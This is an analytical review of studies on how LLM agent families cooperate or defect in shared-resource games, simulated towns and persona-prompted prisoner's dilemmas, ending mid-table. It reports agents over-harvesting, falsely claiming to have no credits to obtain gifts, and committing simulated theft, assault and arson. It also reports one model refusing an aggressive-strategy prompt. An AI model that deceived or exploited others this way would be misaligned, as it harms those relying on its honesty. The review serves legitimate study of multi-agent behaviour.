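| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o Mini | 1.3 | 0% |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o Mini | 3.7 | 0% |

GPT-4o Mini often reduced its catch after the others spoke to it. In one conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed out that a GPT-4o Mini agent had caught more than everyone else, and proposed a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o Mini agent admitted that it had taken 20 tons to get ahead and agreed to the limit. If one agent does this and the other four are careful, 40 tons of fish remain after the first month and recover to 80, so the group has time to persuade it. If three or four agents do it, the fish may be gone before the group starts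 talking.

GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 both did almost perfectly in self-play, but only DeepSeek-V3 could cope when one agent in the group was GPT-4o Mini. Self-play therefore can't show whether a model can keep a group going when one member takes too much.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write their own rules, including rules to fine members for excessive catches, redistribute fish or expel someone. When fish were abundant, self-government added 22.5 percentage points to the share of runs in which the whole group survived. It gave no advantage when the fishery couldn't feed all five. Agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, but voted them down. Rejecting these laws wasn't necessarily selfish, since no rule could save everyone through fishing alone.

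Real groups also contain members with unequal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every agent in GovSim has the same role and the same right to extract resources.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which the company Emergence AI ran in spring 2026. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Each town was meant to run for 15 days. Agents could move around, talk, write, vote on laws and use more than 120 tools, so they had many more ways to succeed or fail than agents sharing a simulated lake.

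To stay alive, agents had to keep their energy above zero. Energy fell constantly, and agents needed compute credits, the town's currency, to recharge. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its work at regular meetings, where the others voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also receive credits as gifts or steal them.

The prompt described violence as criminal and theft as illegal, but it also listed punching among the ways to gain influence and explained how to steal. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme crime and reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos." A model could treat this as a prohibition or as an invitation to play a villain, so crime counts partly reflect how each model interpreted its role.

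The survival figures below come from Akkil and colleagues. The crime counts, which cover punches, thefts and acts of arson, come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own online account.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | Stable, with 58 proposals and 332 votes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crime still rising at the end |
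| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | All dead within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | All dead in about four days |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | Much debate, crime and death |

Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times" but doesn't say how many. The figures come from one run per town, which the company calls representative. It says the exact numbers varied between runs but the general outcome for each town did not. Readers can't judge how much the runs varied without the other results. The ten agents in a town also aren't ten independent tests, because one fire or theft can affect all of them.

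The Claude town avoided crime, but its agents cast 98% of their votes in favor, which Emergence AI describes as a rubber-stamp dynamic. The town also had the most verified deception. Agents repeatedly told others they had no credits and would shut down without help, when transaction records showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's.

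Begging while holding credits is a small defection, because it takes advantage of other agents' generosity. The count overstates how often this happened, since one false claim sent to five agents counts as five. Akkil and colleagues' classifier flagged 29 messages in the Claude town, including 11 from experiments that agents had announced. They estimate that all 29 came from about six episodes, which the town had enough credits to survive.

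### Why did two towns die?

The GPT-5 Mini town died out because, according to Emergence AI, its agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive. They cast no votes on proposals and hardly explored the town. They committed only two crimes, and nothing suggests that they were exploiting one another. The model may have struggled to plan with so many tools and such a long prompt, or it may not have treated survival as urgent. Either way, the deaths are poor evidence that GPT-5 Mini is uncooperative. Its frequent defection in Affonso's games is more relevant.

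Akkil and colleagues label this outcome "dysfunction without governance", but their definition of that label requires an intact population. By their definitions, it should count as a collapse, as the Grok town does. Putting both in one category would hide how differently they failed, though. The Grok town seems to have collapsed through mutual harm, as its agents attacked one another from the first day. One agent punched another, who hit back immediately, and within 90 minutes a third had stolen credits.

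Violence alone can't explain why the Grok agents died, however. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, Grok's over four days and Gemini's over 15, yet all ten Gemini agents survived. Some of the Grok agents may also have neglected their own survival. One told others that it had no energy and was dying, and begged for one credit, while holding about 15 that it never used to recharge. Akkil and colleagues count its messages as deception, but it was also failing at the basic task of staying alive. A record of how each agent died would help to separate violence from neglect.

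So neither town clearly collapsed through defection, and the Gemini town shows that mutual harm doesn't always lead to collapse. Gemini agents suffered more from harming each other in the donor game, perhaps because punishment there destroyed resources they needed, while a punch in the town didn't.

### Claude agents in the mixed town

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents, peaceful in their own town, adopted intimidation and theft among other models. The company suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but there is much less evidence for this than its account implies.

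The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5 Mini agents and two Claude agents named Kade and Lovely. Lovely committed no violations. Kade committed three in 4,122 actions, all during one episode on day 10. After a Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the public library, Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice.

This could be retaliation rather than learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection in Affonso's games, so a Claude agent that responds to an attack is behaving consistently with those results. The Claude town can't show whether Kade's conduct changed, because nobody there burned down Kade's home. To test for learning, researchers would need to see whether Claude agents started to attack others who had done nothing to them, which Kade didn't do.

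The change among Grok agents was larger. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbors restrained them. But the Grok town's figure covers all ten roles, while the mixed town had Grok agents in only three, including scientist and intelligence specialist. It would be fairer to compare those three roles in both towns.

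Gemini agents committed most of the crime in the mixed town. Of these agents, Flora committed 114 violations and Mira 102, but Anchor committed only three. Flora committed 13 times as many violations per action as Anchor. Flora's role was to reshape the town's economy and Mira's was to run social experiments on other agents, so their assignments may have encouraged different behavior. Their histories in the town also differed.

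The published counts for this town are inconsistent. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes, while the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237. The same paper attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The broad pattern would hold with either count, but precise comparisons of crime rates may depend on which one is used.

According to the company's account, seven of the ten agents in the mixed town had died. That is a simpler explanation for why crime leveled off than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have learned restraint.

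### Unequal models and a company's own test

The models are poorly matched by cost tier, although Akkil and colleagues describe them as matched. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast belong to their developers' cheaper tiers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a mid-tier model. Claude Haiku would have been a closer match. This could matter a great deal because, among the Claude 3 models, only the largest ever saved the resource in GovSim, and the larger Claude models also cooperated more in Affonso's games. Emergence AI also ran Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off, so the result may not apply when reasoning is on.

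The town results therefore support a claim about Claude Sonnet 4.6 under these prompts, not a comparison of the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families. Akkil and colleagues warn against treating the results as model rankings. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's town was the most socially stable, but it repeated the company's figures and so adds no independent evidence.

Emergence AI built the platform, chose which runs to publish and assigned the outcome labels. It also uses the results to argue that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning limits on their actions that developers can check mathematically. This doesn't make the numbers false, and the company has released its prompts and the logs of the published runs. But an outside group would need to run the towns several times, using models of similar size and rotating their roles, before anyone could say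 which family keeps a town going best.

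## Do the families obey when told to be selfish?

The families do not obey consistently. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, cooperated less when researchers gave it a selfish character, but it still cooperated in about two moves out of five. In a 2026 experiment on newer models, calling a model selfish made Claude and Gemini cooperate less at most payoff sizes, had almost no effect on GPT, and made Qwen and Grok cooperate more. When every penalty in the game was 1 or less, calling the models selfish made all five cooperate more. These reversals look more like confusion about the game or the instruction than kindness.

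In these experiments the model chooses every move itself and sees the results so far, whereas the models that Willis and colleagues tested only wrote selfish strategies in advance.

### Five kinds of persona for GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 characters from five groups of three. The altruistic group included a selfless philanthropist, the cooperative group a community organizer, the competitive group a ruthless equities trader who enjoys outsmarting others, and the selfish group a cunning strategist and a shrewd businessperson. The control group had neutral roles. Phelps and Russell combined these characters with random changes to details that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters and the order of the two options, to make 450 different prompts. They ran these prompts on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5.

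Under each prompt, the models played the six-round prisoner's dilemma against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit for tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. The models also played the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other must accept. The game has one round and the other player can't retaliate, so a selfish player has no reason to give anything.

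| Persona group | Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative characters raised GPT-3.5's cooperation rate 6 points above the control group's, and selfish characters lowered it 15 points below. Most of the 21-point gap between the two groups therefore came from GPT-3.5 following the selfish description.

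The remaining 41% is better explained by GPT-3.5's tendency to return cooperation than by kindness that survived the prompt. Kindness should also have appeared in the dictator game, but the selfish characters gave almost nothing there. With the March and June versions, the odds that a selfish character would cooperate were about 2.8 times as high against a tit-for-tat partner that opened with cooperation as against a partner that always defected. The odds were also much higher against a partner that always cooperated, even though a calculating player would have exploited that partner.

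The November version followed the selfish prompts more fully and came closest to Phelps and Russell's prediction that selfish characters would cooperate as little as possible with every partner. Its selfish characters had only about 1.5 times the odds of cooperating with the friendlier tit-for-tat partner, a difference that didn't meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

### Does it matter whom the model thinks it is playing?

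Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested four newer models in a two-player public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, both players received 10 points and could contribute any number of them. The total contribution was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player, a net loss of only 0.2 for the contributor. If both contributed everything, each earned 16 points per round, compared with 10 if neither contributed.

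One prompt told the model to prioritize collective welfare, another told it to maximize its own payoff, and a neutral one gave only the rules. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, in all nine combinations of prompts. For each combination, Long and Teplica ran 100 games in which they told each model that it was playing "another AI agent", and another 100 in which they falsely told each model that it was playing itself.

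They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. This time they didn't ask the models to explain their choices, and they stopped restating the rules and the opponent's name in every round. The table shows how each model's contribution changed when it believed it was playing itself, averaged over the opponent's three prompts.

| Model | Study 1, collective prompt | Study 1, selfish prompt | Study 2, collective prompt | Study 2, selfish prompt |
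|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In Study 1, every model except Llama 4 contributed much more under the selfish prompt when it thought it was playing itself. (Long and Teplica write at one point that pairs of selfish models contributed less, but their own figures and conclusions show an increase.)

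A selfish player that expects an exact copy of itself to reach the same decision should contribute, because it is in effect choosing between 16 points each and 10 points each. Long and Teplica noticed that models occasionally remarked on their opponent's similar reasoning ability. If the models contributed more for this reason, they were not resisting the selfish prompt. But this reasoning can't explain why GPT-4o and Qwen3 contributed less under the collective prompt.

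The increase may also have a simpler cause. Long and Teplica say they included the selfish instruction in the prompt that names the opponent, but the full Study 1 prompt in their appendix omits it. If the models received the prompt in the appendix, those "selfish" models were never told to be selfish. The increase would then be evidence of obedience, because models contributed less when they did have the instruction.

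Study 2 fits this explanation, because both versions of its prompt include the instruction and the increase disappears. However, Study 2 also left out the requests for reasons and the reminders, which could account for the change. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes reacted to the reminders in Study 1. In one game it counted a "SEVENTH reminder" and interpreted the repetition as a growing emphasis on competition. Long and Teplica released their code, so it should be possible to check which prompt they used.

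Even under the first explanation, the selfish prompt seems to have had some effect. The largest increase was 4.2 points, for a selfish Qwen3 playing a collective Llama 4. Contributions are capped at 10 points, so Qwen3 must have averaged 5.8 or less when it was told it was playing another AI agent. By the same reasoning, selfish Claude Sonnet 4 averaged at most about 6.1 against a collective GPT-4o. Both models kept a large part of their points, even though they would have given up little by contributing them.

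GPT-4o also followed the prompt in Study 2. Its contributions stayed steady or rose over the 20 rounds under the collective and neutral prompts, but declined under the selfish one. Llama 4 was less responsive to the prompts. It defected in the last round under all of them, even when told to prioritize mutual benefit.

In a third study, Long and Teplica had four copies of the same model play one another, all with the same prompt. When told that the others were the same model, selfish Qwen3 agents contributed up to 2.5 points more, while selfish Llama 4 agents contributed less. The difference wasn't significant for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o. Here the agents had the selfish instruction whether or not they were told this, so the Qwen3 result is better evidence that naming the opponent can weaken a selfish prompt, though only for that model.

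### The same game at ten payoff scales

Han and colleagues tested whether the size of the payoffs changes how models respond to a persona. Their interrogation game originally had penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10. They multiplied all four by the same number, using ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000.

Multiplying every penalty by 1,000 leaves defection just as attractive relative to cooperation, much as converting a price from dollars to cents doesn't make the product more expensive. In theory, a player who cares only about the penalties should make the same choices at every scale.

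Han and colleagues tested five models in five languages at ten penalty scales. They used all four pairings of cooperative and selfish personas and repeated each game ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate, averaged over both personas, rose from 27% at the smallest scale to 91% at twice the original penalties. GPT-5.4 Nano's rate ranged from 44% to 68%, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 68% to 87%, Qwen3's from 40% to 49% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. Changing the stakes usually affects people modestly and tends to push them in the same direction within a game.

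Claude's narrow range hides a large change. The next table gives the persona effect, in percentage points, at six of the ten scales. A negative number means the model cooperated more as a selfish player than as a cooperative one. The last row shows a sixth model, which Han and colleagues left out of their main comparison because Google had labeled it a preview.

| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 0.25 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
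|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −21 | −23 | +21 | +18 | +16 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −17 | −10 | +2 | −5 | +6 | +10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −34 | −58 | +12 | +24 | +20 | +23 |
| Qwen3 235B | −90 | −92 | −81 | −70 | −60 | −57 |
| Grok 4.20 | −45 | −43 | −26 | −32 | −21 | −23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +55 | +60 | +64 | +69 | +70 | +69 |

For Claude and Gemini 3.5, the effect changes sign between the multipliers 0.1, where the largest penalty is 1, and 0.25, where it is 2.5. Han and colleagues describe this as a boundary at 1, but the switch could occur anywhere between those two penalties. At the larger multipliers, both models did what the persona line suggested. The effect on GPT at those multipliers averaged 2 points, which isn't clearly different from zero. Qwen and Grok shifted in the opposite direction from the one the persona line suggested at every multiplier.

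A model's family predicts little here. The two Gemini models belong to the same tier and have neighboring version numbers, but they responded differently to the instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the opposite of what it was told at small scales, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most obedient of the six models, followed the instruction at every scale.

The scale effects are unlikely to be due to chance. When Han and colleagues repeated part of the Gemini 3.5 experiment at four scales, the cooperation rates differed from the original ones by less than 4 points. They also found that writing the same penalties to three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini 3.5's cooperation by about 1 point, while moving from the 0.1 scale to the original scale with three decimal places changed it by nearly 10.

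Most models' scale effects also appeared in the first round, before a partner's behavior could have influenced them. Gemini 3.5's cooperation varied by 37 points across the scales in round 1 and by 19 points afterwards. The stated penalties evidently affected its play from the start.

### Differences between languages

Cooperation also depended on the prompt's language, but no language made all the models more cooperative. At the original scale, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time in Chinese and 26% in Vietnamese, while GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86% of the time in English and 47% in Arabic. Cooperation changed most across scales in English for every model in the main comparison except Claude. Grok, for example, cooperated 14% of the time in English at the smallest scale and 100% at the largest.

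The five prompts differ slightly in meaning, so these figures shouldn't be read as evidence about culture. The Chinese and Arabic versions describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the model to maximize its reward. Han and colleagues took the prompts from an earlier project and kept this inconsistency so that their results would remain comparable.

The inconsistency may explain part of Grok's behavior. At ten times the original penalties, Grok cooperated almost always in English, French and Vietnamese, and about 70% of the time in Chinese and Arabic. The persona can't have made any difference in the first three languages, so its average effect of −21 points at that scale must have come almost entirely from Chinese and Arabic, where it would have averaged about −51. The pattern at the largest scale is nearly the same.

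Because the prompts also differ in language, this doesn't prove that the contradictory goal caused Grok's results. Nor can the contradictory goal explain Qwen's results. At the smallest scale, Qwen did the opposite of the instruction in all five languages, including the three with a consistent goal. Its persona effect averaged −90 points across the languages, and since no single effect can be below −100, the effect in each language must have been −50 or lower.

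### Why would "selfish" raise cooperation?

Over all ten scales, Qwen cooperated 80% of the time when the prompt described it as selfish and only 7% when the prompt described it as cooperative. A prosocial default that overrides the instruction to be selfish could explain high cooperation under both personas, but not why Qwen usually defected when described as cooperative.

Han and colleagues think the interrogation story is the most likely cause for Qwen and Grok. A "cooperative" suspect in a police interview helps the police, usually by informing on a partner, which the game scores as defection. This explains why Qwen defected when the prompt called it cooperative. It explains less well why Qwen didn't also defect when the prompt called it selfish, since a selfish suspect still wants a smaller penalty and defecting always gives one.

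A model might also have read the penalties as rewards. This would produce the whole reversal, because the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the cooperative and selfish options swapped. The table shows one player's payoff at the original scale.

| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Number in the prompt | Effect if it is a penalty | Effect if it is a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
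| A | A | 6 | Second worst | Second best |
| A | B | 0 | Best | Worst |
| B | A | 10 | Worst | Best |
| B | B | 2 | Second best | Second worst |

If the numbers are penalties, a selfish player chooses A and a cooperative one chooses B. If they are rewards, a selfish player chooses B and a cooperative one chooses A, because B earns more whatever the partner does, but two players who both choose A earn 6 each instead of 2. Han and colleagues count B as cooperation, so a model that mistook the penalties for rewards but followed its persona would appear to do the opposite of what it was told.

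Qwen's results fit this pattern closely. If this is what happened, Qwen was probably trying to obey the selfish prompt when it cooperated 80% of the time, but misunderstood the game. Han and colleagues confirmed that they had recorded the payoffs correctly, but they note that this doesn't show the models understood them. An easy way to find out would be to ask each model before play which option would give it the smaller penalty.

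Neither misreading explains why Claude and Gemini 3.5 reversed the persona only when the numbers were small, since the story and the word "penalty" were the same at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest that models may represent numbers below 1 differently because such payoffs are rare in text. A model might also treat decimals between 0 and 1 as rewards because they often represent scores or probabilities of success, where higher is better, but nobody has tested this.

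They also suggest that the persona line may influence the model more when the penalties look trivial, because the line stays the same as the penalties shrink. That could explain a stronger persona effect at small scales, but it doesn't explain a reversed one unless the model already associates the persona with the wrong option.

A new version of the experiment could separate these explanations. It could describe the same choice as an investment, which would remove the police from the scenario, and list earnings instead of penalties, so that higher numbers would be better. If Qwen then followed its persona, confusion about the original version would be the obvious explanation. If "selfish" still raised its cooperation, the cause would have to be something about the word itself.

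Option B was always the cooperative choice in Han and colleagues' study, so a model that just preferred the label B would look steadily cooperative. Phelps and Russell avoided this problem by randomizing the names and order of the two options. It is most important to check for a label preference in Grok, which chose B almost every time in three languages when the penalties were ten times the original.

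### Did any model refuse to be selfish?

A model could also resist by refusing to play a selfish role. The experiments with published counts show little sign of this, but their methods aren't designed to detect it.

Phelps and Russell excluded games in which GPT-3.5 refused to play or gave an invalid answer. They planned 6,480 prisoner's dilemma games per persona group, and comparing that with the number they analyzed shows how many they lost. They lost 10% of the games with selfish characters, 14% with competitive ones, and 4% with cooperative ones, which was the lowest rate. They also lost 15% in the control group, which had no selfish role to refuse, so most of the selfish characters' lost games probably had a cause other than an objection to the role.

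When Han and colleagues couldn't identify a choice in a model's reply, they asked again, and after three failed attempts they recorded a defection. This rule could count a principled refusal as selfishness and so understate a model's resistance. They kept detailed records for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none of its 40,000 decisions needed a second attempt. Half of those decisions came from agents with the selfish persona, so that model never refused the role.

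For the other models, the only safeguard was a check that flagged any run in which more than 2% of decisions ended as automatic defections. If all the runs passed, refusals can't have changed the cooperation rates much. A model that occasionally objected before choosing an option also wouldn't show up in these counts, because its reply would still contain a valid choice.

Giving a model a one-line selfish persona in a game with imaginary penalties is only a mild test of whether it will refuse to act selfishly. A model might play a selfish character in a game and still decline to cheat a real customer.

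### Resistance by model

Half of the agents in each of Han and colleagues' conditions had the selfish persona, so the selfish agents' cooperation rate is the model's average rate minus half its persona effect. At the eight larger scales, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 42% of the time on average and had a persona effect of 21 points, so it must have cooperated about 32% of the time as a selfish player and 52% as a cooperative one.

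By this direct measure, Claude Haiku was the least resistant of the five main models at the larger scales. This contrasts sharply with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generosity in the donor game, although Haiku is a small model and the games differ. Grok had the highest rate, at 95%, but its cooperation fell to 65% under the cooperative persona, so part of that 95% may come from the same confusion as Qwen's.

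The evidence of resistance is stronger for GPT-5.4 Nano. At the larger scales, it cooperated 63% of the time as a selfish player, and the persona had almost no effect. In English, it averaged 86% at those scales, so it cooperated at least 72% of the time under the selfish persona, even if it always cooperated under the cooperative one. But we can't tell whether it was holding to a cooperative default or ignoring the persona line. Gemini 3.5 also cooperated close to 63% of the time as a selfish player, but it reached 86% as a cooperative one, so the persona clearly affected it.

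The table shows both measures for the prisoner's dilemma. "Small penalties" refers to the two scales where no penalty exceeds 1. GPT-3.5 played a version with dollar earnings.

| Model | Cooperation when selfish, usual payoffs | Persona effect, usual payoffs | Cooperation when selfish, small penalties | Persona effect, small penalties | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | +21 | Not tested | Not tested | Partial obedience |
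| GPT-5.4 Nano | 63% | +2 | 56% | −14 | Indifference or a mild cooperative default |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | +21 | 50% | −22 | Partial obedience, reversed at small penalties |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 64% | +22 | 97% | −46 | Partial obedience, reversed at small penalties |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27% | +68 | 36% | +58 | Strong obedience |
| Qwen3 235B | 76% | −68 | 94% | −91 | Misreading of the game or the persona |
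| Grok 4.20 | 95% | −30 | 58% | −44 | High cooperation at usual payoffs, with some misreading |

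## What selfish strategies do the families write, and which spread?

Google's Gemini 3.1 models often write aggressive or selfish strategies that cooperate more than those from the Claude and GPT models tested beside them. In these tests, a model writes its strategy in advance instead of choosing each move. The pattern doesn't hold for the whole Gemini family, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception. Which strategies spread depends on group size. Aggressive strategies usually lose to cooperative ones in two-player games, but selfish strategies take over in groups of 64.

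### Writing the strategy in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model received the rules and an attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and described a strategy in ordinary language. GPT-4o then turned every description, including Claude's, into a Python program, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds.

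Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompts. The default prompt used the language of game theory. The refine prompt also asked the model to criticize its first draft and rewrite it. The prose prompt hid the game in a story, such as a trade negotiation, and the model later converted its plan into a strategy for the game.

Having a model write its strategy as a program separates what the model takes aggression to mean from its skill at carrying it out. Models that choose each move can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies them, whereas a program applies its rule in every round. People can inspect the program before using it, and it takes little enough compute to run in large populations. No model rewrites the strategies as they spread, so unlike in the donor game, any change in the population comes from selection and chance.

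A strategy written as a program can't communicate with its partner, and it can't change its approach unless the model planned for that. Errors in the code also affect how cooperative or selfish the model appears. The method can hide refusals too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story in which academic researchers could hide findings from a colleague. Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering, and refusals were no longer a problem. The earlier refusals are clearer evidence of resistance to a selfish role than anything in the live games, but the change of setting kept them out of the results.

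### How aggressive are the aggressive strategies?

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows how often each model's aggressive strategies cooperated under the default prompt when playing against strategies by the same model. The first two rows come from the 2025 study.

| Model | Cooperation with aggressive opponents | Cooperation with cooperative opponents |
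|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.6% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 63% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks the most ruthless in the first column, but not in the second. When its aggressive strategies met its cooperative ones, each side cooperated in about 30% of rounds and earned 1.89 points per round. That score implies that when one side cooperated, the other almost always defected. Each would have earned 1.9 points per round if they had never cooperated in the same round (5 points in 30% of rounds, 0 in another 30% and 1 in the remaining 40%), but only 1.6 if they had always cooperated in the same rounds (3 points in 30% of rounds and 1 in the rest).

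Tit for tat produces this pattern when it meets a copycat that opens with defection. Two copycats that both open with defection never cooperate. Claude's 0% may therefore come largely from strategies that open with defection but would return an opponent's cooperation. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated only 3% of the time even with cooperative opponents, so they are much closer to defecting unconditionally.

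The neutral strategies provide a baseline that many experiments with selfish prompts lack. Against the same neutral opponents, Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated 37 percentage points less than its neutral ones. The drop was 71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 86 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By this measure too, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the instruction most and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted it least.

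Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies cooperated slightly more with aggressive opponents than with cooperative ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's did the reverse. Zúñiga Bolívar's description of the newer model as closely mirroring the older one is therefore wrong for aggressive strategies. The comparison between generations is also imperfect because GPT-4o wrote all the code in 2025, while each developer's own model wrote it in 2026.

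The refine prompt, which has a model criticize and rewrite its drafts once, made Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies much more cooperative with one another. They earned 2.43 points per round, up from 1.00 without it, when they didn't cooperate at all. A score of 2.43 requires cooperation in at least 47% of rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refined aggressive strategies earned 2.16, so Claude's cooperated about as much or more. The ranking in the table holds only for the default prompt.

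### Which attitude takes over in pairs?

Both studies then let the attitudes compete in populations of 12, using a standard model of evolution called a Moran process. Everyone plays everyone else. The process then copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until only one attitude is left. If aggression had no advantage, it would take over in a third of runs when it starts with 4 players and two thirds when it starts with 8, matching its starting share.

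| Model (default prompt) | Aggression wins, starting with 4 of 12 | Aggression wins, starting with 8 of 12 | Starting with 8 of 12, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |

GPT-4o's 66% is almost exactly what chance predicts, because aggressive and cooperative players have the same average payoff at the start. An aggressive player earns 1.81 points per round against each of the seven other aggressors, 2.09 against each of the two cooperative players and 2.26 against each of the two neutral ones, an average of 1.94. A cooperative player earns 1.55 against each of the eight aggressors and about 3 against each of the three other players, which also averages 1.94.

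This balance is unstable because GPT-4o's aggressive strategies do better against one another than its cooperative strategies do against them, so with more aggressors, aggression does better than cooperation. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) warn in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, a shorter account of the GPT-4o results, that an aggressive population could therefore sustain itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressors have no such advantage. They earn 1 point per round against one another, while the cooperative players earn 1.89 against them. Even when aggressors start as the majority, they average 1.32 while the cooperative players average 2.19. Aggressive strategies that cooperate more do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's, the most restrained of the four newer models', won 14% of runs when they started as a third of the population, while the other three models' won 2%. A model that resists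 an aggressive instruction may therefore produce strategies that spread more easily but do less harm when they spread.

GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four in the sense that its populations often ended up cooperative. The model followed the instruction to write aggressive strategies almost completely, but those strategies earned so few points that selection often removed them. Averaged over the three kinds of opponent, they earned 45% as much as its cooperative strategies did.

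Mistakes help aggressive strategies, as the last column shows, where each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite. Willis and colleagues suggest that such errors hide aggression, because a player can't tell an exploitative defection from an accident. Errors also disrupt cooperation between cooperative strategies. Under the default prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points per round against one another without errors and 2.07 with them, so an aggressive strategy had less of an advantage to overcome.

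Zúñiga Bolívar calls the developer the strongest correlate of these outcomes, but the design can't establish this because it includes only one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the default prompt with an even start and no mistakes, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed significantly from the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those three didn't differ significantly from one another. Zúñiga Bolívar also calls Gemini 2.5 Flash systematically the most aggressive, although without mistakes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies won slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash's on average across the three prompts.

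The 500 simulated runs per condition make the figures look more certain than they are. Repeating the simulation reduces the effect of chance within it, but every run draws on the same 25 strategies per attitude. Asking the model for another 25 could change the result, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges.

### From pairs to groups

In 2026, Willis and colleagues studied larger groups, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each of two attitudes, selfish and collective, in each of three games: the public goods game, the collective risk dilemma and the common-pool resource game. This produced 9,216 programs. Each attitude was expressed by four words, which for the collective attitude were "altruistic", "benevolent", "prosocial" and "collective". The programs had access to the number of opponents who had cooperated in each round, but not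 to which ones.

To compare the programs, the researchers ran each one through every possible history of a four-player, seven-round game. A program's behavioral fingerprint is the list of its cooperation rates across those histories. The researchers then measured the separation between a model's selfish and collective strategies, which is the distance between the two average fingerprints divided by the typical spread within each set. A separation near zero means the instruction made little difference compared with the ordinary variation among strategies.

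| Game | Model | Cooperation, collective | Cooperation, selfish | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
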